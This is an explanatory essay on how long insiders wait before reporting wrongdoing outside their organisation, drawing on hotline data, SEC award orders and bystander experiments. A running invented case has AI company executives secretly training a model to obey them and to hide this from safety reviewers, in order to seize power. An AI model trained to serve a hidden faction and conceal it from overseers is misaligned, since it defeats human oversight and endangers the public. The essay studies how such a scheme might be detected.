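# How long insiders wait before reporting wrongdoing outside their organisation

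## What counts as delay, and why it is hard to measure

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing by a current or former worker at the organisation where it takes place. Accountants have reported fraud, engineers have reported unsafe plants, and nurses have reported the mistreatment of patients. Many of them spent weeks or years in doubt, or raising the matter with a manager to no effect, before anyone outside heard about it. Delay matters most when the harm will soon be irreversible. For example, a few leaders of a company that builds advanced AI could one day secretly use its models to take control of the company or a government. Their colleagues might notice only pieces of the plan, and even those who did might not report it in time.

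A report is "in time" if it is made to an outsider within the window, the period when it could still change the outcome. For an ordinary fraud, the window may last years, since prosecutors can pursue the money long after it was stolen. For a covert seizure of power, it might last a few weeks, and nobody inside would know its length in advance.

### Inside and outside

Most researchers still use the definition of whistleblowing in *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 article by the American management scholars Near and Miceli. It covers any disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control, to someone who may be able to do something about them. Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so after reporting it they still have to wait for someone else to act.

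"Illegitimate" conduct is anything that members of the organisation think their employer has no right to do, even if it is legal. It does not include practices they only think could be improved. This matters for AI because the early steps in a power grab, such as giving three people unlogged access to a model, might be legal.

In 1985, scholars disagreed about whether a complaint made inside the organisation counted as whistleblowing. Some reserved the word for people who went public, while others accepted any complaint that went past the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli left the question open because nobody had yet compared the different kinds of complainant. The term now covers both internal and external reports. Lewis, Trygstad and Vandekerckhove (2026), in *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Expression in Working Life*, distinguish internal whistleblowing, to someone in the organisation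 with the authority to act, from external whistleblowing, and they place regulators between the employer and full public disclosure. Internal reports therefore include those made to a manager, a compliance office, a hotline or the board, while reports to a regulator, a legislator, the police or a journalist are external.

### The clock

An invented case shows how the delay adds up. A government is about to buy a model from an AI company. On 1 March a handful of the company's executives begin training the model to obey them and to hide this from everyone else. On 22 March Anna, an engineer, notices training runs that appear in the computing bills but not in the log that the safety reviewers read. The runs could be for a secret product. Three weeks later she opens a file that describes their purpose, and she now believes she is looking at wrongdoing.

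She thinks it over for two weeks, then tells her manager, who promises to ask around but later has nothing to report. She writes to the compliance office, which replies on 31 May that the project has approval and that it considers the matter closed. That day she decides to report outside the company. Finding a lawyer and the right official takes her until 10 June, when a regulator receives her account. On 8 July, the regulator orders the company to halt the sale.

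| Stage | Anna's dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing under way, no witness yet | 1 to 22 March | 21 |
| Recognition time: from first signs to belief | 22 March to 12 April | 21 |
| Decision time: from belief to the first report to anyone | 12 to 26 April | 14 |
| First internal round (manager) | 26 April to 10 May | 14 |
| Second internal round (compliance office) | 10 to 31 May | 21 |
| Hand-over time, up to the external report | 31 May to 10 June | 10 |
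| Hand-over time, until the regulator acts | 10 June to 8 July | 28 |

Anna's total delay, from the first signs to the first external report, is 80 days, not counting the regulator's 28 days. None of her own steps took longer than three weeks, but if the government had switched the model on at the start of June, her report would have arrived too late to prevent it.

Anna's delay can also be measured in several defensible ways. A researcher who counts internal complaints as whistleblowing would say that she blew the whistle after 35 days. The delay is 59 days if it runs from when she came to believe there was wrongdoing to when she reported it to the regulator. Counting only the time she took to make up her mind gives 14 days, and counting from the start of the wrongdoing gives 101. All of these figures are correct, so a figure for delay is of little use unless the reader knows which two events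 it was measured between.

### One decision or a string of attempts

The older model of whistleblowing centres on a single decision. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) summarises the version by Dozier and Miceli (1985), in which a witness becomes aware that an act is questionable, decides to react, and then decides what to do. Miceli and Near later added the reaction of other people in the organisation. The witness weighs what she could lose against what she might achieve, then speaks or keeps quiet. On this view, the delay is mostly the time she needs to make up her mind, and anyone who wants faster reports should try to ease her fears and raise her hopes.

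Near and Miceli set out a somewhat richer scheme of four decisions in a fixed order. The witness decides whether the act is wrong and whether to report it, and then the organisation decides whether to stop and whether to punish the witness. They also allowed the cycle to start again, as when an employee complains to an ombudsman, gets nowhere, and goes public. Because the steps take time, they noted, time is a variable worth attention.

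The idea of reporting as a sequence was there from the beginning, but Vandekerckhove and Phillips object that most later research asked only whether a person had reported, and perhaps whether inside or outside, not what she did when the first attempt failed. They knew of only five earlier studies of repeated attempts. In one of these, Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers and found that many had come to the role almost by accident. They told a line manager, then senior management, each time expecting the listener to put things right, and thought of outside authorities only after that. Hardly any of them foresaw what speaking up would bring. Management's effort to discredit them often turned a worried employee into a determined opponent. In their own study of 868 callers to a British advice line, Vandekerckhove and Phillips also found that reporting usually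 begins inside the organisation.

If that is right, much of the delay lies outside the witness's control. Anna took 14 days to decide to speak, then waited 35 days for her manager and the compliance office. More courage would not have shortened that wait by much, unless it had led her to skip reporting internally. An employer with something to hide could use up the window just by answering slowly.

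Fanchini and van Portfliet (2025), in *Whistleblowing as a Recursive Sequence of Épreuves*, describe whistleblowing as a series of tests (*épreuves*, a term from the French sociologist Luc Boltanski) in which the whistleblower and the organisation keep changing each other's next move. A conference paper, *Modelling the stages of an organisational whistleblower's journey* (2026), sets out stages from the first trigger to the final disclosure outside the organisation, drawing on earlier literature, a case study and interviews with two whistleblowers. Two interviews can help to identify the stages, but they are far too few to establish how long the stages usually last.

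The sequence view does seem closer to how people behave, but the evidence for it comes from samples that favour it. Rothschild and Miethe found their interviewees through a support group for whistleblowers. Vandekerckhove and Phillips concede that their sample probably contains too many failures, because people whose complaints have worked have no reason to ring an advice line. Both samples therefore tend to miss employees who make only one decision because their manager fixes the problem straight away.

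### Witnesses who never report

Many people who see wrongdoing tell no one. Lewis and colleagues cite a comparison of studies across countries in which about half of witnesses reported. Gallup found that 23% of employees had seen or knew of unethical behaviour, and that 43% of those had reported it. *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, a review of the field by Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, cites a 2005 American survey in which 52% of witnesses reported. The figure was 64% in the Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024), a survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries. The surveys asked different people about different things, and much of the misconduct in the last one was bullying or abuse of authority, which is very different from a plot to take over a government. Still, at least a third of witnesses in each survey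 had stayed silent.

Data on delay usually leave out people who never report, because they have no reporting date. This has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose 100 people witness some wrongdoing and 40 of them report it, with a median time of 20 days from the first signs to the first report. Half of the 40 reporters came forward within 20 days, which is 20% of all witnesses, not 50%.

The general rule is a multiplication:

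share of witnesses who have reported by day *t* = share who ever report × share of reporters who have done so by day *t*

With the numbers above, the share of witnesses who have reported by day 20 is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20%. If 64% of witnesses eventually reported, as in the Institute's survey, the same 20-day median would give 32%. In the example, the share never rises above 40%, however long one waits, and the 100 witnesses as a group have no median delay because fewer than half of them ever report.

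Researchers also cannot tell a witness who will never report from one who has not reported yet. The Institute of Business Ethics asked about misconduct in the past year, and some of the people it counted as silent may have reported a month after the survey. Statisticians call such a delay censored, meaning that it is known only to be longer than the time elapsed so far. They have good methods for handling censored data, but these require the date on which each witness first knew of the wrongdoing, and the files of hotlines, courts and newspapers do not include people who tell no one. It would also be unsafe to treat silent witnesses as slower versions of the people who do report, because Vadera and colleagues concluded in 2009 that researchers knew little about what separates the two groups.

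### Long-running wrongdoing and famous cases

Investigators can often establish when a fraud or a cover-up began, but the time from then until its exposure may be longer than an insider's delay, because a witness may learn of the wrongdoing only later. If the executives in the invented case had begun three years earlier, the wrongdoing would have lasted more than three years by the time of the external report, but Anna's delay would still be 80 days. Among the callers to the British advice line, the wrongdoing had lasted less than six months in 43% of cases and between six months and two years in another 33%. Vandekerckhove and Phillips warn that these figures do not show how long the caller had been raising the matter. They do give a rough upper limit on how long the caller had known of the wrongdoing, since nobody can have known of it before it began.

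Well-known cases often have reliable dates, because journalists, courts and the whistleblowers themselves have gone over them, but the people in them are unusual. Samples drawn from press reports tend towards high-profile cases, as Vandekerckhove and Phillips point out, and samples drawn from court files consist of people for whom things went badly enough to sue. In *Should I tell?*, Olesen (2025) studied the autobiographies of 14 whistleblowers. Such books describe in detail how a person comes to the decision, but few employees who report something publish a memoir.

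It is hard to say whether relying on famous cases makes estimates of delay too long or too short. A long struggle makes a better story than a short one, so famous cases may be slower than typical ones. But every famous case ended in disclosure, so the record leaves out people who gave up halfway, which makes delays look too short. A dated case can show that someone once got information out in a few days, but not how often others in the same position would.

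Following people as events unfold would give better evidence, but few studies do this. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of what follows a report and found that most research in the field collects data at only one point in time. Whistleblowers surveyed or interviewed afterwards have to reconstruct the dates from memory. The report itself may have left an email behind, but the first sign of wrongdoing probably left no such record. When Anna saw some odd entries in a bill on 22 March, for example, she had no reason to write down the date.

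## How long reports take in the available data

No dataset measures the total delay between the first signs of wrongdoing and a report outside the organisation for a representative sample of witnesses. The available figures cover parts of that delay for two very different groups. People who report through their employer's own system usually do so within days or weeks of the incident. Among people whose delay in reporting to an outsider was recorded, most waited about two years or more, but these delays were recorded only because a regulator thought they were too long.

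### Reports to the employer

The largest set of figures by far comes from NAVEX, which sells hotline and case-management software to employers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers the 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations, which together employ about 77 million people. All of the reports were internal. Some came in by telephone or through a website, and others began as conversations with a manager or human resources staff.

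For each report, NAVEX counts the days between the alleged incident and the report. The typical gap was 7 days in 2022 and 8 days in each year from 2023 to 2025.

The 8-day figure is a median of medians. NAVEX takes the median gap between incident and report at each organisation, then the median of those values. This stops a few huge employers from dominating the result, but it also means the figure describes a typical organisation rather than a typical report. Suppose there were only three organisations. One receives 10 reports with a median gap of 3 days, another receives 200 with a median of 8, and the last receives 50,000 with a median of 40. The median of the medians is 8 days, even though about half of all the reports came 40 days or more after the incident.

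The median gap differed a good deal between organisations. It was under 10 days in 56% of them, but 30 days or longer in more than one in six, and at least 60 days in 8.5%. Within the typical organisation, the mean gap was 24 days, three times the median, which happens when a few reports come very late. For example, if nine people report after 8 days and a tenth after 168, the median is 8 days and the mean is 24.

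The gap also depends on what the report is about. NAVEX's figures for 2025 are in days, and the percentiles again compare organisations rather than individual reports.

| Type of allegation | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 15 | 47 | 151 |
| Misuse or misappropriation of assets | 9 | 29 | 67 |
| Business integrity | 8 | 22 | 57 |
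| Workplace conduct | 8 | 19 | 52 |
| Other | 7 | 21 | 74 |
| Environment, health and safety | 5 | 12 | 37 |

In one in ten organisations, the median report about accounting came at least 151 days after the incident. Extreme values like this are unreliable because accounting makes up only about 4% of reports in a typical organisation, so an employer with 50 reports a year might have two about accounting. The difference between accounting and the other categories seems more reliable. The median for accounting has been between 15 and 17 days for three years running, while no other category has gone above 10 days.

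Anna, the engineer in the invented case, would probably have her complaint filed under business integrity, which in NAVEX's scheme includes bribery, conflicts of interest and data privacy. Accounting fraud may be a better comparison, though, because the people behind it usually hide it. A worker who sees a colleague fall from a ladder knows about it at once, but false invoices may go unnoticed for months. NAVEX counts those months in the gap between incident and report, although nobody could yet have reported the fraud. The 15 days may therefore reflect concealment more than hesitation. NAVEX presents the gap as a clue to an organisation's culture, particularly how much people there fear retaliation, but it is a weak clue without the date on which each reporter found out.

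The same problem affects comparisons between regions. NAVEX's *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) groups reports by the location of each organisation's headquarters, and gives a median of 7 days for North America, 13 for Europe and 14 for Asia and the Pacific. NAVEX suggests that North Americans may trust their employers more to act. The difference may also come from how reports reach the system. In North American organisations, 42% of reports came by a route other than the hotline or the website, generally in person, compared with 29% in Asia and the Pacific. Someone who mentions a problem to a manager the next morning might have taken much longer to fill in a form. The overall median is close to the North American one because more than four-fifths of the data come from that region.

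### What the eight days include

NAVEX counts from the alleged date of the incident, but wrongdoing that goes on for weeks has no single date. Anna wrote to the compliance office on 10 May. The gap would be 70 days if she gave the date the secret training began (1 March), 49 days if she gave the date she saw the first odd entries (22 March), and 28 days if she gave the date she opened the file (12 April). If she gave the date of the most recent secret run, the gap might be only one day.

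The figure therefore overstates how long people hold back when nobody knew about the incident at first. It understates the delay when the reporter has put up with something for months and gives the date of the latest episode, which is probably common with bullying and harassment. This understatement could be large, because complaints about workplace conduct make up just over half of the reports in a typical organisation.

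NAVEX includes only organisations that received at least ten reports in the year, which excludes many small firms and those where hardly anyone speaks up. Employers that pay for such software may also take complaints more seriously than those that do not. The data omit concerns that employees raise with a manager who never enters them in the system. About a tenth of the reports came from third parties, such as suppliers and customers, who often have less to lose than employees. The typical organisation confirmed only 44% of its reports, so many were mistaken or impossible to prove.

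NAVEX has a commercial interest in making hotlines look useful, which is more reason to doubt its explanations, such as the one about trust in North America, than its dates. A more serious limit for studying external reports is that NAVEX measures the delay only until the employer receives the complaint. The typical organisation then took another 28 days to close the case, and the figures do not show how many people gave up on the organisation and took their complaint elsewhere.

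### Reports to a regulator

Figures on external reports are much scarcer. The most useful ones come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays awards to people whose information leads to a successful case. It can pay less to people who waited unreasonably long to report, and its order may then state how long they waited. In fiscal year 2021, the SEC (2022) found unreasonable delays of about two years to more than five in seven matters.

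The SEC has penalised some people for much shorter waits. Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes an award of roughly $350,000 that the SEC reduced because the recipient waited eight to nine months after learning of the misconduct. Orrick's *SEC awards whistleblower $1.5 million after reducing amount for reporting delay* (2018) concerns someone who waited over a year and came forward only after learning that the SEC was already investigating. In another order, the SEC took account of delays of 20 and 23 months by two people who both provided significant information. Whistleblower Network News reported a wait of about two years from the first suspicion, and the law firm Outten & Golden describes a person who waited nearly three years and told the SEC only after leaving the job.

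A few orders make it possible to separate recognition time from decision time. One person received $3.2 million after reporting conduct they had first observed four years earlier. They realised that it might break securities law only 17 months before reporting it, according to Investment Executive, a trade publication. Recognition therefore took about 31 months, nearly two-thirds of the total.

In another case, the whistleblower went to the SEC about three years after first having concerns and about a year and a half after reporting them internally, according to Whistleblower Network News. NAVEX's method would have counted only the time up to the internal report, which was about half the total delay.

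The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2020) describes a wait of 45 months from when the claimant first learned of the misconduct. The claimant resigned after about three years and contacted the SEC seven months later. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2021) gives a delay of about 33 months, but this is measured from when the claimant first believed violations were occurring. It excludes any time the claimant took to recognise the misconduct, so the total delay may have been longer.

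Eight of these ten waits lasted between 20 months and four years. This does not show that people usually take that long to approach a regulator, because the SEC has much more reason to state the length of a delay when it cuts an award than when a report was prompt. Researchers therefore tend to have no figure to collect for prompt reports. Outten & Golden (2026) describe an order in which the claimant had promptly alerted the SEC to an ongoing investment scheme, which led to an investigation, and the SEC applied its usual presumption in favour of the maximum award.

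Most recipients of SEC whistleblower awards are not penalised for reporting late. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records eight awards reduced for unreasonable delay in a year when 48 people received one. If each of the eight went to one person, one recipient in six was penalised. Some of the others may also have waited a long time, since the SEC excuses some delays, such as when the person spent part of the time trying to get the company to fix the problem.

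Award recipients are also an unusual group. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, although two individuals sent some 12,000 of them. It pays awards only for cases that bring in more than $1 million in penalties, so recipients do not include people whose information led nowhere or to a smaller case. Some recipients are also not whistleblowers in the sense used here. In 2021, the SEC classed only about 60% of them as current or former insiders. And because payment can come several years after the tip, a recent order may describe a decision someone made years earlier.

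Claimants also have a financial reason to make their delay look short, and the SEC often has to ask them when and how they learned of the misconduct. SEC staff check the record, but the claimant may be the only one who knows when they first became suspicious. In the 45-month case, the claimant wanted the SEC to start counting no earlier than August 2011, when the agency first named unreasonable delay as a ground for reducing awards, but the SEC refused.

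### Lawsuits over fraud against the government

The American False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and receive a share of any money recovered. Each lawsuit is an external report with a definite filing date. Calculating the delay also requires the date when the person who sued first saw signs of the fraud, which the court file may not contain.

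Legal deadlines show how long people can wait before suing, though the usual delay could be far shorter. Constantine Cannon's *Whistleblower Question of the Week* (2025) explains that the deadline is six years after the violation, or three years after the government learned of the fraud or should have learned of it. Nobody can sue after ten years.

Filing rules would distort any sample of lawsuits. People who wait past the deadline lose their right to sue, so the slowest cases would be missing. If several employees sue over the same facts, only the first to file can receive an award, which gives the others little reason to file. Delays in court records would therefore look shorter than delays among everyone who knew of a fraud. Awards from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, add little information about delays. Constantine Cannon mentions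 an award of roughly $700,000 that the agency had reduced partly for unreasonable delay, but doesn't say how long the person waited.

### How long fraud lasts

A 2024 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, found that the median fraud among 1,921 cases went on for 12 months before anyone detected it. Like any figure that runs from the start of the wrongdoing, this does not measure how long an insider waited to report. It also covers frauds discovered by any means, including an audit or an accident.

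The median of 12 months gives a sense of how long people can keep a fraud hidden at work. For a covert project that lasts only a few weeks, the time before any colleague notices could matter more than the time a colleague then takes to decide what to do. But the study includes only frauds that were detected, and undetected ones may have lasted longer.

### Why the figures cannot be added up

All these figures, including NAVEX's 8 days, come from reports, awards or detected frauds, so they leave out people who witnessed wrongdoing and did not report it. Those people made up 36% of witnesses in the Institute of Business Ethics' 2024 survey.

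Even less is known about reports to a regulator. The SEC's orders show that some people who eventually came forward had waited for years, but not what share of witnesses ever approach the agency or how long the typical person takes to do so.

The two sets of figures cover different people, so together they don't show that a typical witness takes 8 days to tell the employer and another two years to tell a regulator. NAVEX's reporters are often complaining about a colleague's behaviour, so most have no obvious reason to contact a financial regulator. The people in the SEC's orders knew about breaches of securities law serious enough to bring large penalties. They may have taken far longer than 8 days to raise them at work, or may never have done so.

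The available data do not show how many of the people who report quickly inside their organisation would also report quickly outside it if their employer ignored them. Researchers could find out by asking a random sample of employees, including those who stayed silent, when they first noticed something wrong and when they told each person. People would misremember some of the dates, but even rough answers would improve on the present figures.

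| Source | Stage measured | Median or range | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVEX, reports in 2025 | Alleged incident to internal report | 8 days in the typical organisation; 15 for accounting | Covers only logged reports, mostly in North America |
| SEC award orders | First signs, knowledge or belief to report to the SEC, depending on the order | 8–9 months to more than 5 years | Covers only waits that the SEC thought unreasonable |
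| False Claims Act deadlines | Violation to lawsuit | Legal limit of 6 years, or up to 10 in some cases | A legal limit, not an observed delay |
| Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2024 | Start of fraud to detection by any means | Median of 12 months | Includes time when no witness knew; omits undetected fraud |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 2024 | Whether witnesses had reported at all | 36% had not | No dates; some may have reported later |

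## Recognising that something is wrong

Most of a whistleblower's delay can pass before they recognise that something is wrong, as it did for one of the SEC award recipients. Most of the evidence on why recognition can take so long comes from experiments, many of which put strangers in a sudden emergency rather than employees in one that develops slowly.

### From noticing to acting

In the 1960s the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley began to study why people who witness an emergency often fail to help. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* outlines their model, in which a bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, decide that she is responsible for doing something, work out what to do, and do it.

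An employee can get stuck at any of these steps. Anna looked at both the computing bills and the safety reviewers' log, which few people at her company would have done. She then took three weeks to interpret the mismatch, because companies keep many legitimate secrets. An employee who suspects wrongdoing may assume that the auditors or the compliance office already know about it, because catching it is their job. If she decides that reporting it is up to her, she may not know which official to call, and even if she knows, she may be too afraid to call.

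Other people's behaviour can make wrongdoing harder to recognise. People who are unsure what they are looking at tend to watch how others react. If everyone does this at once and nobody looks worried, they may all conclude that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and according to Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, it is especially common in emergencies where the cues are unclear. If five people on Anna's team saw the odd entries in the bill, each might assume the others were silent because they knew of an innocent explanation. A question in a meeting could clear this up, but whoever asked it would risk looking foolish or alerting the people responsible.

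People who recognise wrongdoing do not always report it. For her doctoral thesis, *Bystanders and whistleblowers*, MacCarthy interviewed nine people who had raised concerns at work and two colleagues who had stayed silent about the same incidents. Both bystanders knew about the problems, gathered evidence and spent time in doubt, then reached a tipping point but chose to say nothing. Two people are too few to show how common this is.

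### An experiment on shared responsibility

A witness who thinks that others could act may feel less obliged to act herself, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. The classic test of it, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), measured how fast people reported an emergency. Each student sat alone in a small room and discussed college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The intercom cut him off after 125 seconds. The students believed that only one microphone worked at a time, so they could not find out what anyone else was doing.

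The main comparison involved 52 women. Some believed that only they could hear the seizure, while others believed that one or four other students could hear it too.

| Apparent witnesses | Reported before the voice was cut off | Time to report | Chance of at least one report by the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| The participant and one other | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
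| The participant and four others | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for a group of real witnesses. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of reporting by a certain time, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With five witnesses, that is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. Each person in the larger group was much less likely to report, but because there were more of them, the victim's chance of getting help by the time the voice stopped would have been about the same as with a lone witness. The larger group did worse at the start. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had gone for help, but none of those who thought four others were listening had.

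The formula assumes that the witnesses decide independently. That was reasonable in the laboratory, where they could not hear one another, but colleagues see the same calm faces and get the same reassurances from the same manager. At the extreme, if all five always decided alike, the chance of a report would be only 31%. A company therefore can't count on someone speaking up just because many people have seen something.

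Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still undecided about helping, rather than having decided against it. Yet no student who had held back for three minutes after the fit ever reported it, although the experimenters waited for six. Those who thought others were listening said that this had made no difference to them, which suggests that interviews with witnesses would miss the effect. Later, 65 of the students ticked the thoughts that had crossed their minds. The most common was that they hadn't known exactly what was happening, which 26 of them chose even though they had heard a man choking over an intercom.

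Later research generally supports the basic result. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a review of the field, reports that many studies have found people less likely to help when others are present. But the effect seems to weaken when the danger is obvious. In the experiment reported in *The unresponsive bystander* (2006), participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. According to the British Psychological Society, when he was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. The researchers had expected the difference to shrink, partly because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly.

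A covert attempt to seize power would be extremely dangerous but hard to recognise. If clarity is what weakens the bystander effect, employees would be most likely to wait for one another early on, when they have only an odd entry in a bill, and less likely once someone has found a document setting out the plan.

### Wrongdoing that grows in small steps

People might also be slower to recognise wrongdoing that builds up gradually. The best-known experiments on this are in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), but one of the two authors no longer believes the results.

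In the first of these experiments, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected estimates of how much money it held. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned more by approving high estimates but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found they had approved a bad one. The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the reported approval rate was 52% after the gradual rise and 24% after the sudden jump.

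In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators account for the data in their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original results, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He never had access to the raw data. According to The Atlantic, Harvard's investigators concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers. GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025) reports that she became the first member of the university's faculty to lose tenure. She denies any wrongdoing. The 52% and 24% figures should not count as evidence, though the paper still appears in teaching material such as Ethics Unwrapped.

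Separate evidence suggests that people get used to wrongdoing. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) ran seven experiments, six of them preregistered. People judged a misdeed less harshly after reading the same description of it several times. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, researchers texted headlines about corporate misconduct to 607 American adults during their daily lives. After 15 days, the participants rated that misconduct as less unethical than misconduct they had not read about before. An employee who sees the same irregularity every week may likewise become surer that it is happening and less troubled by it. But these experiments repeated a fixed description, so they do not show what happens when the conduct gets steadily worse.

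Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, asked auditors to assess the risk of fraud in a scenario where an executive either had or had not already broken a minor rule. The earlier violation made no difference to their assessments, but they saw a higher risk when the chief financial officer was unkind and aggressive. In a companion experiment, however, controllers and executive MBA students were more willing to overstate earnings under a kind and relaxed finance chief. The auditors had associated fraud with the wrong kind of boss, and employees who trust a likeable leader might make the same mistake.

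It is also unclear whether wrongdoers tend to move in small steps. In research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people cheated at twice the rate when the opportunities grew gradually. But in the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, severe corruption was more likely when the chance came all at once. If wrongdoers usually go straight to serious misconduct, their colleagues will have a clearer sign that something is wrong.

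### Pieces of a plan

Dividing up the work can hide a plan even from alert colleagues. In the invented case, Anna has known about the unlogged training runs since 22 March, and two of her colleagues might also have noticed something that month. On 25 March Ben, who manages outside contractors, gets a request for thousands of sample conversations in which a model obeys three named executives over everyone else. His director says they are for a demonstration. On 29 March Chloe, who works in security, has to give the same three executives access to a model without the usual logging, and is told this is for a confidential merger. All three have an explanation that could well be true.

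Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much they lose by not comparing notes. Say that each of them starts with a 1 in 1,000 belief that the executives are plotting something, and that each sign is ten times as likely if there is a plot as if there isn't. Each sign then multiplies the odds by ten:

one sign: 1:999 × 10 = 10:999, or about 1%

three signs: 1:999 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000:999, or about 50%

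Anna, Ben and Chloe would each sensibly go back to work if they saw a 1% chance that something was wrong, but any of them would want to look further at 50%. If they had talked on 29 March, they would have reached 50% a week after Anna's first sign and two weeks before she opened the file that convinced her.

The numbers are made up, and the calculation treats the three signs as independent. A secret but lawful project might explain all three, and the second and third would then add much less evidence of wrongdoing. Still, each witness can be reasonable in doing nothing even when their combined knowledge would justify alarm.

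Darley and Latané compared their experiment to a murder in New York that people had watched from separate apartments. The neighbours could see that others were watching but couldn't talk to each other, though talking might have made it easier to act. Confidentiality rules can also keep witnesses from talking to each other. Ben and Chloe are worse off than the neighbours in one way, because neither knows there are other witnesses. Diffusion of responsibility should affect them less, since they have no one to leave the problem to, but they also have no one to help them work out what they have seen.

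### The case for waiting

Someone who is only 1% sure of wrongdoing is nearly always mistaken, and acting on that suspicion can hurt innocent people. Tom Tripp, a professor of management, and his co-authors reviewed earlier research and concluded that employees should often keep their initial concerns to themselves for a while. Waiting gives them time to check the facts, find allies and reduce the risk of retaliation, according to Washington State University's *Silence can be golden for whistleblowers*. Tripp notes that gossip is often wrong and that a witness may have heard only one side of a complicated story. NAVEX's data fit this view, since the typical organisation confirmed fewer than half of its reports. Tripp also thinks that three weeks of apparent fact-gathering made the 2019 complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine more credible.

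These are good reasons to wait, but the review did not test whether people who waited fared better than people who spoke up immediately. Tripp makes an exception for emergencies, advising that "unless your office is literally on fire, it's better to slow down."

A covert seizure of power might be an emergency with no obvious warning signs. Whether an insider should wait for more evidence depends on how much stronger the report would become and how likely it is still to arrive in time. If a regulator would have a 20% chance of acting on what Anna could report today, and a 60% chance of acting on what she could report after three weeks of collecting documents, she should wait only if there is more than a one in three chance that the later report would be in time (0.20 ÷ 0.60). It almost certainly would be for an ordinary accounting fraud, but it might not be for a plan that could be complete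 within a month. Anna would have to guess all of these probabilities, and the calculation leaves out both the harm to the executives if they are innocent, which favours waiting, and the chance that her searches will alert them if they are guilty, which favours reporting early.

### Whether urgency makes people speak

The closest experiments on time pressure concern software projects, where employees are often reluctant to tell their managers that a project is in trouble. Researchers call this the mum effect. In *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, Park, Im and Keil (2008) concluded that managers may be able to make people more willing to report defects by stressing how little time there is to fix them before delivery. The effect of urgency may be weak. In a 2006 conference paper with the same title, urgency influenced willingness to report only indirectly, by changing some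 other judgement.

Both papers deal with how willing people were to report, not how soon they would do it. The news was about defects, and it would go to a manager who could gain from hearing it in time. In the 2008 paper, employees could also become more likely to speak up when an outside supplier was at fault, as long as the supplier could not hide the problem entirely. Anna suspects her own company's executives, who would have every reason to hide both the problem and the deadline.

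## Deciding to speak: fear, loyalty and the gains from waiting

By 12 April Anna believed she was looking at wrongdoing, but she told nobody for another two weeks. A witness at this stage may fear for her job or feel she owes her colleagues silence. She may also expect to gain by waiting, because her evidence might improve or someone else might speak first.

Few researchers have measured how long insiders take to decide to report wrongdoing. Most have studied whether people report it, or say they would, which can show why witnesses hesitate but not for how long.

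### What people expect to do

Researchers often ask people whether they would report an imaginary case of wrongdoing, but the answers can be badly wrong. For *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) staged an unethical request at VU University in Amsterdam and compared what 149 students did with what another 138 expected to do.

Each student met a stern, formally dressed experimenter, who asked for the names of a few fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome in which six people had spent time in isolation, unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on because stopping would have spoiled the data. He wanted to repeat the experiment on students, whose brains might be more sensitive to isolation. He asked the student to write a message persuading the friends they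 had named to take part, and mentioned the possibility of similar paid work later.

The experimenter left for three minutes to give the student time to think. He then took the student to a second room with a computer and left for seven minutes. The message had to include at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and it could not mention any harm. The second room also contained a mailbox and forms from a university committee that was supposedly deciding whether to approve the research. A student who thought the research unethical could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously. The researchers had made up the whole story, and told the students so at the end.

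| | Obeyed | Refused | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the 149 students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What the other 138 predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
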